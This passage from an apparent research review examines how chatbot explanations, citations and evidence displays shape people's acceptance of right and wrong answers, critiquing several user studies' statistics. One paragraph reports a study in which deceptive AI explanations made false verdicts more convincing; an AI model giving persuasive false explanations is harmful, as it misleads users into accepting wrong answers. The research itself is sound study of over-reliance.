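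Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta's output, for example, included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People gave the right answer 30.3 per cent of the time when an explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7 per cent when it did not. Even so, about 70 per cent accepted an answer that conflicted with its explanation.

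The researchers didn't add these contradictions to ChatGPT's replies; ChatGPT produced them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Also, every answer that contained a contradiction was wrong, which was not true in the later experiment with the videos.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 did so for all four replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0 per cent of the time if they clicked, 24.2 per cent if they saw links but didn't click, and 19.5 per cent if they saw no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even after clicking, people accepted 63 per cent of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

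Some participants used the links sensibly, and 45 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. But 29 said they had rejected answers when Theta gave no sources. This couldn't have helped them, because Theta gave links equally often with right and wrong answers.

### The best display depends on how often the chatbot is right

Theta was right only half the time, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge was much worse than the best chatbots of the time. Their results can still give a rough estimate for a better chatbot, using the accuracy formula from the invented example of ten questions. For a chatbot that is right nine times in ten and shows only sources, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8, or 69.2 per cent.

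The last column of the table shows the accuracy of someone who accepts every answer.

| How often the chatbot is right | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% | 50% |
| Nine times in ten | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% | 90% |

Sources alone give the best result when the chatbot is right half the time. Once it is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, sources combined with an explanation give the best result, and they still do at 90 per cent. An explanation alone overtakes sources alone at about 75 per cent. Explanations become more useful as the chatbot improves because they encourage people to accept its answers, and more of those answers are right.

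Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Showing explanations along with sources, rather than sources alone, would lead people to accept about 59 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. That would be worthwhile for trivia questions. But for questions about drug doses, sources alone would be safer if accepting a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

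These estimates assume that people would treat a more accurate chatbot exactly as they treated Theta, which the last column of the table shows is unlikely. Participants rejected between a fifth and a third of the right answers, so with any chatbot that is right more than about 55 per cent of the time, they would have done better to accept every answer. People who used such a chatbot every day would probably learn to trust it more, and would then accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

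The estimates also assume that the questions are equally hard whatever the chatbot's accuracy. A chatbot that makes one mistake in ten probably makes it on a difficult question, where users are less likely to notice it. Its explanations may also contain fewer contradictions that would reveal the mistake.

Each figure in the original results comes from 308 answers and has a margin of error of four to five percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, sources alone and the combination are practically equal when the chatbot is right half the time. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact crossing points.

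### Hard questions, good links and no conversation

Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory. They wrote 32 based on two children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. Guessing would have produced about half right answers, so most people must have been inclined towards the wrong answer. This explains why participants accepted Theta's wrong answers more often (78.2 per cent) than its right ones (67.2 per cent) when it gave only an answer. People would probably catch more errors on a subject they know something about.

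Users also can't always expect links as good as these, which came from the AI search engine Perplexity and all led to real, relevant pages. Kim and colleagues suspect that poor links would make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. Other researchers have examined this possibility with random citations.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same query, one objectively better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. Naming sources had the strongest positive effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored the sources when the question was subjective.

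Theta also never replied to participants' follow-up questions. In the think-aloud study, one person noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. A live conversation may therefore help people who have already noticed something odd. However, people opened sources more often in the think-aloud study than in the online experiment (64 per cent of the time against 26 per cent), perhaps because a researcher was watching, so people at home may behave more like the online participants.

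### Earlier fact-checking results and a task with nothing to look up

An earlier fact-checking experiment found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims were written to be hard to judge, and half were false. One group of 16 people saw only the claims. Four other groups of 16 also saw, respectively, Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

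The table separates the claims ChatGPT judged correctly from those it got wrong, and shows how often people were right about each.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

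Overall, people were right 74 per cent of the time with an explanation and 73 per cent with passages, compared with 59 per cent when they saw only the claim. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than random guessing.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims. By the formula used for Theta, explanations would produce more right answers than passages only if the verdict was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. That is close to the 75 per cent at which explanations alone start to do better than sources alone in the later experiment. With groups of 16, the closeness may be luck. Still, the same trade-off appeared with different questions, an older model and full passages instead of links. People who saw only passages did better when the verdict was wrong,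 perhaps partly because they had no verdict to over-rely on.

In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) gave 95 participants a task with no outside facts to check. Participants read a short "mystery post" and samples by two writers, then decided which writer had written the post. After answering, they saw an AI system's choice, which was wrong in 5 of 10 trials, and could change their answer.

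One group saw only the AI's choice of author. Another also saw an AI-written description of the writers' styles, and a third saw the post rewritten in each candidate's style, on the assumption that the real author's version would need fewer changes. The last group saw both the description and the rewrites.

The first column of results shows how often people replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one, as a share of all trials in which the AI was right. The second shows how often they kept a right answer against the AI's advice, as a share of all trials in which the AI was wrong.

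| What people saw with the AI's choice | Corrected their own mistake | Resisted the AI's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Description of style | 14.2% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites | 12.5% | 54.2% |
| Both | 15.7% | 32.2% |

No type of explanation improved overall accuracy, although every group became more confident after seeing the AI's choice. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell in all four groups, most sharply in the group that saw both explanations. That fall was statistically significant, and it is convincing because the researchers compared each person's answers before and after the advice. Other differences in the table are harder to interpret because each group had only about 24 people, and groups that started with more right answers had more right answers to keep.

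Bao and colleagues consider the rewrites promising. But the rewrites are weaker evidence than the labelled training examples that helped people catch a classifier's mistakes, because a model generated the rewrites and they have no correct answers attached.

The lack of an overall gain is consistent with the experiment with Theta, in which explanations improved total accuracy by only about three percentage points when the chatbot was right half the time. A study of 95 people could easily miss an effect that small.

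### Why explanations make people accept wrong answers

Researchers have offered several accounts of why explanations increase over-reliance. One is that people avoid hard thinking when they can, so they may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. If so, the content of the explanation should hardly matter, and people who enjoy thinking should be harder to mislead.

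The fluency account assumes that people take in at least some of the explanation and find its smooth, detailed writing persuasive. If so, a clumsy or contradictory explanation should persuade fewer people.

A third account is that people may decide, perhaps unconsciously, that checking an explanation is not worth the effort. If so, they should catch more errors when checking is easier or when a right answer earns them more.

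Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people over-rely on it. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI system suggested an exit, and its suggestions were usually about 80 per cent accurate. It explained each suggestion by showing a route to the exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

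Drawing the route on the maze made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, because following a line was much less work than solving the maze. But when the researchers wrote the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation.

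The researchers also tried a version in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent.

These results are good evidence that the effort needed to check an answer affects reliance. They are also evidence against the idea that any explanation raises reliance simply by being present, since the written directions did not. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that studies of explanations and reliance still disagree, and these results may help explain why. A passage of training text would probably be more like the written directions than the blue line, because readers would have to find any conflict with the answer themselves.

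But the effort of checking can't fully explain what happened with Theta. Someone who finds an explanation too much trouble to check could ignore it, and would then accept as many wrong answers as someone who never saw it, as happened with the written directions. Theta's explanations instead led people to accept more answers than they did without them, so something about the explanations must have been persuasive.

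The content of an explanation seems to account for part of its effect. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people judged information with an AI's help. False verdicts were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, but people found the explanation less credible if the conclusion didn't follow from it. This result and the effect of Theta's contradictions suggest that at least some people notice whether an explanation makes sense.

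*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) provides some further evidence that simply including an explanation doesn't make an answer more persuasive. In the study, 99 people rated AI suggestions for news headlines. When they rated each suggestion separately, explanations made no significant difference to trust, even when the explanations were deliberately false. They preferred suggestions with explanations only when ranking several side by side. However, average ratings were already close to 4 out of 5, and a headline has no single right answer.

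Low effort probably still plays a part. Theta's correct explanation about Brazil is about 80 words long and would take roughly 20 seconds to read. But when answers had no links, adding an explanation increased the average time per question by only about 2 seconds for right answers and 10 for wrong ones, so many people must have skimmed the explanation or spent less time thinking about the question. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, participants also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. In the authorship task, the people who saw both explanations over-relied most and reported the largest drop in mental burden.

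Laziness does not seem to fully explain over-reliance, because people who enjoy effortful thinking are not always less prone to it. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and showed low confidence, explanations increased over-reliance among these people and reduced it among those who don't enjoy such thinking. In the experiment on deceptive AI, a tendency to reflect before answering did not reliably protect people either. Perhaps people who engage more with a persuasive but false explanation are sometimes more likely to believe it.

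The best-supported theory is that explanations help people catch errors when they make answers easier to check. Chatbot explanations can do harm partly because their content is persuasive. It is hard to tell whether people fail to check because it takes too much work or because they are lazy, since a bonus could work either by making checking worthwhile or by overcoming laziness.

### Giving the arguments against an answer

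If one-sided explanations persuade people too easily, a chatbot could also present the case against its own answer. When Si and colleagues tried this, people correctly judged 56 per cent of the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged, up from 35 per cent with an ordinary explanation. Sometimes ChatGPT couldn't argue for the wrong side and gave the same verdict twice, which was a useful clue. But people's accuracy on claims ChatGPT had judged correctly fell from 87 to 73 per cent, because it could also argue convincingly for the wrong verdict.

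In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the idea with a more recent model, DeepSeek R1. They showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four with right answers and four with wrong ones.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
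|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but in their data people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the reasoning. Arguments for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by only four points, which could be chance because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The result for two-sided arguments is more encouraging, but their advantage over showing nothing is also uncertain.

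Participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with only 56.5 per cent for the AI's own written reasoning. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of how the AI reached its answer.

Two-sided arguments have the opposite weakness to ordinary explanations, because they make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. The earlier experiment's results imply that people would get more claims right with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones only if the chatbot was right less than about 60 per cent of the time. In the later experiment, that threshold was about 64 per cent. If the chatbot were right 90 per cent of the time, the earlier results imply that people would get about 82 per cent of claims right with one-sided explanations and 71 per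 cent with two-sided ones.

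## Experiments and chat records on citations and checking

In the experiment with Theta, links to web pages helped people reject some wrong answers, though most participants never opened one. Even an unopened link may reassure people, because it suggests that the answer is supported. The links in the studies below led to web pages, research papers or calculations, not to training data.

### Relevant and random citations

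In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested the comforting effect by attaching links unrelated to the answer. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own. The researchers cut each answer to three sentences, added zero, one or five citations, and asked participants to rate their trust in it from 1 to 10. Each citation appeared as a small number that showed a web address when participants hovered over it.

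Some participants got relevant pages, which the software found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got random pages from searches for earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages did not contribute to the answer, because the software found them afterwards.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations raised trust by a statistically significant but small amount, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and trust was not detectably higher with five citations than with one. After adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

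According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even with random citations. Subtracting one estimate from the other gives a gain of about 0.13 points, but the group sizes imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The only direct test compared answers without citations (average trust 7.73) with answers whose random citations people had checked (7.55), and the difference was not significant.

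The analysis also seems to treat ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. Some people rate everything highly, so this makes the results look more certain than they are. If ratings by the same person correlated at 0.3, for example, the margins of error should be nearly twice as wide. The gain from relevant citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between relevant and random ones would not.

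There is still good reason to expect random citations to reassure people, because they look exactly like relevant ones until someone holds the mouse over them. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 per cent. For the rest, they could not tell whether the cited page was relevant. The lower trust in the random group may be due to chance differences between the groups, or to participants remembering an irrelevant address they had seen earlier.

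Participants who checked a citation tended to trust that answer less. Because they chose which answers to check, this doesn't establish that checking lowered their trust, though the abstract makes it sound as if it did by describing a decrease in trust when people checked. Someone who doubts an answer has a reason both to check its source and to rate it low, so the two would go together even if checking changed nobody's mind. Ding and colleagues' own theory, that people monitor what they don't trust, is consistent with this explanation.

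They also compared ratings for the three questions before and after each check and found no significant change, even when the citation was random. To measure the effect of checking, an experimenter would have to choose at random which answers people must check. Some of the recorded checks may also have been accidental. Of the people who saw five citations, 58 per cent checked at least once, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw one, perhaps partly because the mouse is more likely to brush against one of five numbers than a single one.

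Nobody scored the chatbot's answers for accuracy, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake.

### Choosing between two answers

Łajewska and Balog deliberately made one answer in each pair worse, so they knew which answer deserved more trust. Their 21 participants made 300 comparisons, first without an explanation and then with one. They favoured the better answer in 84 comparisons at first and in 165 after seeing the explanation.

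This is a large improvement, but the explanations were unusually explicit. When the worse answer had no sources, the display included the words "no traceable origin". Chatbots don't normally flag invented answers. Being asked the same question again after getting new information may also have led people to think they should change their minds.

The finding that sources raised trust on factual questions but not subjective ones comes from participants' written comments, and no statistical test compared the two kinds of question. One participant wrote that subjective questions don't need sources, which makes sense because citing a web page can't settle which Marvel film is best. But six people made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the comments may reflect the habits of a few people.

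The paper's introduction also calls source attribution the strongest influence on trust. In the results, showing people a list of supporting passages moved them from the worse answer to the better one in 23 of 100 comparisons, and linking individual statements to passages did so in 27. The difference is too small to show which works better.

### Evidence for each claim

A reader given a link to a long document still has to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps with this search. It splits both a chatbot's answer and the research papers the answer is about into separate claims, then matches the two sets. When a user clicks on a claim in the answer, the tool highlights the matching claim in a paper and its evidence. It also lists, in red, relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

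Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one writing task and a plainer tool for another. The plainer tool also had citations, which participants could click to see the passage behind a sentence. The study therefore compared detailed evidence with ordinary evidence, and had no condition without evidence. In each task, participants had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration.

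On a seven-point scale, average trust in the model was 3.68 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the plainer tool, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To measure reliance, the researchers compared each participant's final text with the draft. A score of 1 meant the person had changed nothing. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the plainer tool, which was not a significant difference.

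A study of 26 people is too small to establish Martin-Boyle and colleagues' conclusion that greater caution did not change behaviour. With that many participants, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.57 standard deviations. The published figures imply a margin of error for the reliance scores of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, depending on how consistently each person edited across the two tasks. PaperTrail could therefore have led people to rewrite about a tenth more of the draft without the study detecting it, although the result is evidence against a much larger change.

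Another limitation of the measure is that someone who used PaperTrail to find and correct a false number would score almost the same as someone who accepted the whole draft, because the correction changes only one word. Nobody assessed whether the final texts were more accurate.

Many participants had little chance to act on their doubts. More than half mentioned the time limit, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because delays had kept them from using the evidence. A faster tool might change behaviour more, but the effect might be even smaller if everyone were included.

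When a chatbot analyses a user's own data, there may be no document to cite. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, attach the calculation to each claim. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3 per cent of an online shop's users abandon their purchases before checkout. Holding the mouse over the figure shows that the system selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, found that 67.3 per cent put something in their cart and 36 per cent reached the checkout, and subtracted the second from the first. These steps produced the figure and let a reader check it, so they serve as both a causal explanation and a justification, which a web citation seldom does.

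In each of two experiments, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten such claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of them saw only the claims, a third also saw the code behind the claims, and a third saw the steps in plain form. All ten claims were right in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second.

| Average accuracy rating | Claim only | With code | With steps |
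|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Right claims, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

In the second experiment, people who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones as more accurate than the right ones. Those who saw the steps of the calculation could easily tell them apart, but the display marked the wrong claims and the faulty part of the calculation in red, so they may have relied on the colour without following the steps. A chatbot that could detect its own errors this reliably would do better to correct them than to mark them.

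The code is a better test of whether people can find errors themselves, because it had no red marks. Seeing it raised ratings of right claims and lowered ratings of wrong ones, but the wrong ones fell only to about zero, meaning that people were undecided about them on average. This was still an improvement over seeing no evidence. However, the code appeared beside every claim and the task was to judge accuracy, so nobody had to decide whether checking was worth the effort.

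Marking the errors also made the chatbot seem less reliable. People who saw the steps rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for those who saw the code.

When a chatbot makes both a chart and a conclusion about it, the chart can look like independent support for the conclusion. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people without training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. Some charts were too cluttered for anyone to check ChatGPT's conclusions against them, and some conclusions had no basis in the chart. The researchers identified limited checking as a recurring problem across 60 sessions.

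### What people write back to chatbots

To study doubt outside an experiment, Biswas and Lin looked for signs of it in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 conversations in two collections, one of conversations that people had shared publicly and one from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share theirs.

A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. "Where does it say that?" would count as checking, because the user asks for support, and "The notice says Monday" would count as challenging, because the user disputes the answer. A user who simply carried on counted as accepting it. Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as "scrutiny", which made up 28.7 per cent of these replies.

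A human reviewer agreed with the model's label on 89 per cent of 200 replies it had labelled as checking and 92 per cent of 200 it had labelled as challenging. The reviewer did not look for cases the model had missed, so the true rate of scrutiny could be higher. The records also don't show whether the answers were right, so a high rate of scrutiny is not necessarily a good sign.

The answers gave users little to inspect. About 32 per cent contained wording that appealed to research, experts or another authority, and 1.3 per cent contained a web address. In a small sample of the apparent appeals to authority, about a third were false matches, which would reduce the 32 per cent to about 21 per cent. Links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. Among answers from the search engine Perplexity that seemed to cite something, about 40 per cent had no source left in the record.

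People checked or challenged some kinds of answer more often than others. Biswas and Lin compared the number of checks and challenges with the number of acceptances, adjusting for topic, answer length and other factors. A ratio of 1.73 means there were about 17 checks or challenges for every 100 acceptances where there would otherwise have been 10.

| Feature of the answer | Ratio for checking | Ratio for challenging |
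|---|---|---|
| Partial refusal to answer | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Suggestion to check or confirm | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

In the chat records, users scrutinised the chatbot more after an answer that contained a link, whereas one might expect less scrutiny if links mainly comforted people. This doesn't mean that links make people sceptical, because a user who already doubts the chatbot may ask for a source, get a link, and keep arguing. The statistical model for links also adjusted more coarsely for differences between chatbots, because links were so rare.

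The task mattered too. When people wanted technical help, expressions of uncertainty went with slightly more checking and less challenging. Overall, an answer's wording poorly predicted the user's next reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the answer's features scored 0.551, while predictions from the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.592.

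Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, more than 70 per cent of replies contained scrutiny. Users who questioned one answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation. The most likely explanation is that some users question answers throughout a conversation, or some subjects lead them to, and that questioning one answer does little to make people question the next.

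Chat records miss any check that a user makes in another window. If someone reads the agency's notice and finds that the chatbot was right, they may continue without mentioning it, which Biswas and Lin's method would count as acceptance. If the notice contradicts the chatbot, they may write back with a correction, which would count as a challenge, or close the chat and leave no reply to classify. The records also don't show whether users clicked on links.

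### Who decides to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot was wrong half the time and always provided links. Participants could also search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Only 54 checked some answers but not others. Checking looks more like a habit than a response to particular answers, and people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. In written comments, 115 participants said checking depended on circumstances, which suggests that many were less selective than they believed.

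The chatbot's own links made up 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages that people opened, so even people who checked everything rarely used the links to do it. Searching independently can be sensible, since a chatbot may choose pages that agree with it. The share may differ elsewhere, because the display made searching easy, with a web search button below the chatbot, and people willing to install a tracking extension may not be typical.

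Chat records alone would have left out most of the checking in the experiment. Participants sent the chatbot no message for 75 to 80 per cent of the questions, while 68 per cent of participants opened at least one ordinary web page during the task.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the chatbot itself. Yazan and colleagues describe this as an effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who searched the web and found the chatbot was wrong could have reported lower trust as a result. People were also more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

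Familiarity with AI terms did not predict whether people checked. But people who were more familiar with the terms gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong, so knowing about chatbots might help people evaluate what they find. Participants rated their own familiarity, though, and the study did not teach anyone about chatbots, so other differences between people could explain the result.

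In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, most of them young and studying or working in technical fields, and found almost no relationship between trust and checking. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that people always check less as they trust more. After Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation was −0.12, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.04, so people who trust more might still check slightly less.

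The survey doesn't necessarily contradict the browser records. In Pyae's survey, which had one question about checking, 67 per cent said they double-check information before acting on it. Someone who checks only the few answers they act on could honestly say this. They might also count asking the chatbot again as a check, which trusting people tended to do in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

### Attitude, agreement, looking and accuracy

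These studies seem to disagree partly because they recorded different things.

| Study | Attitude | Agreement or use | Looking at evidence | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Trust in each answer | Not measured | Mouse over a citation | Not measured |
| Łajewska and Balog | Preferred answer | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Trust in the model | Amount of draft kept | Clicks | Not measured |
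| Law and colleagues | Rating of each claim | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Biswas and Lin | Not measured | Visible reply | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pyae | Stated trust | Not measured | Stated habit | Not measured |
| Yazan and colleagues | General trust in chatbots | Choosing the chatbot's answer | Pages opened | Measured |
| Kim and colleagues | Confidence | Choosing the chatbot's answer | Links opened | Measured |

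In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations raised trust, and most people saw only the citation number, not the source behind it. PaperTrail's more detailed evidence, which listed what the answer had left out, lowered trust. Seeing that evidence exists may be enough to reassure people, but seeing the evidence itself can raise or lower trust, depending on how well it supports the answer. This is why ratings of right and wrong data claims moved in opposite directions, though the red marks also contributed.

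People who agree less often with a chatbot's mistakes do not necessarily answer more questions correctly. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm, emoji-filled version of their chatbot. These participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than other participants did, but did not clearly differ in how many questions they got right. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

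Opening a page does not always help. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened links rejected more wrong answers, and the links mostly led to accurate pages. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which websites disagree, and had made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results. For example, the chatbot named Asian elephants as the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins had done so five years earlier, but the elephant study became better known, and many pages repeat the mistake. Someone who checked that answer carefully could easily have become more confident in it.
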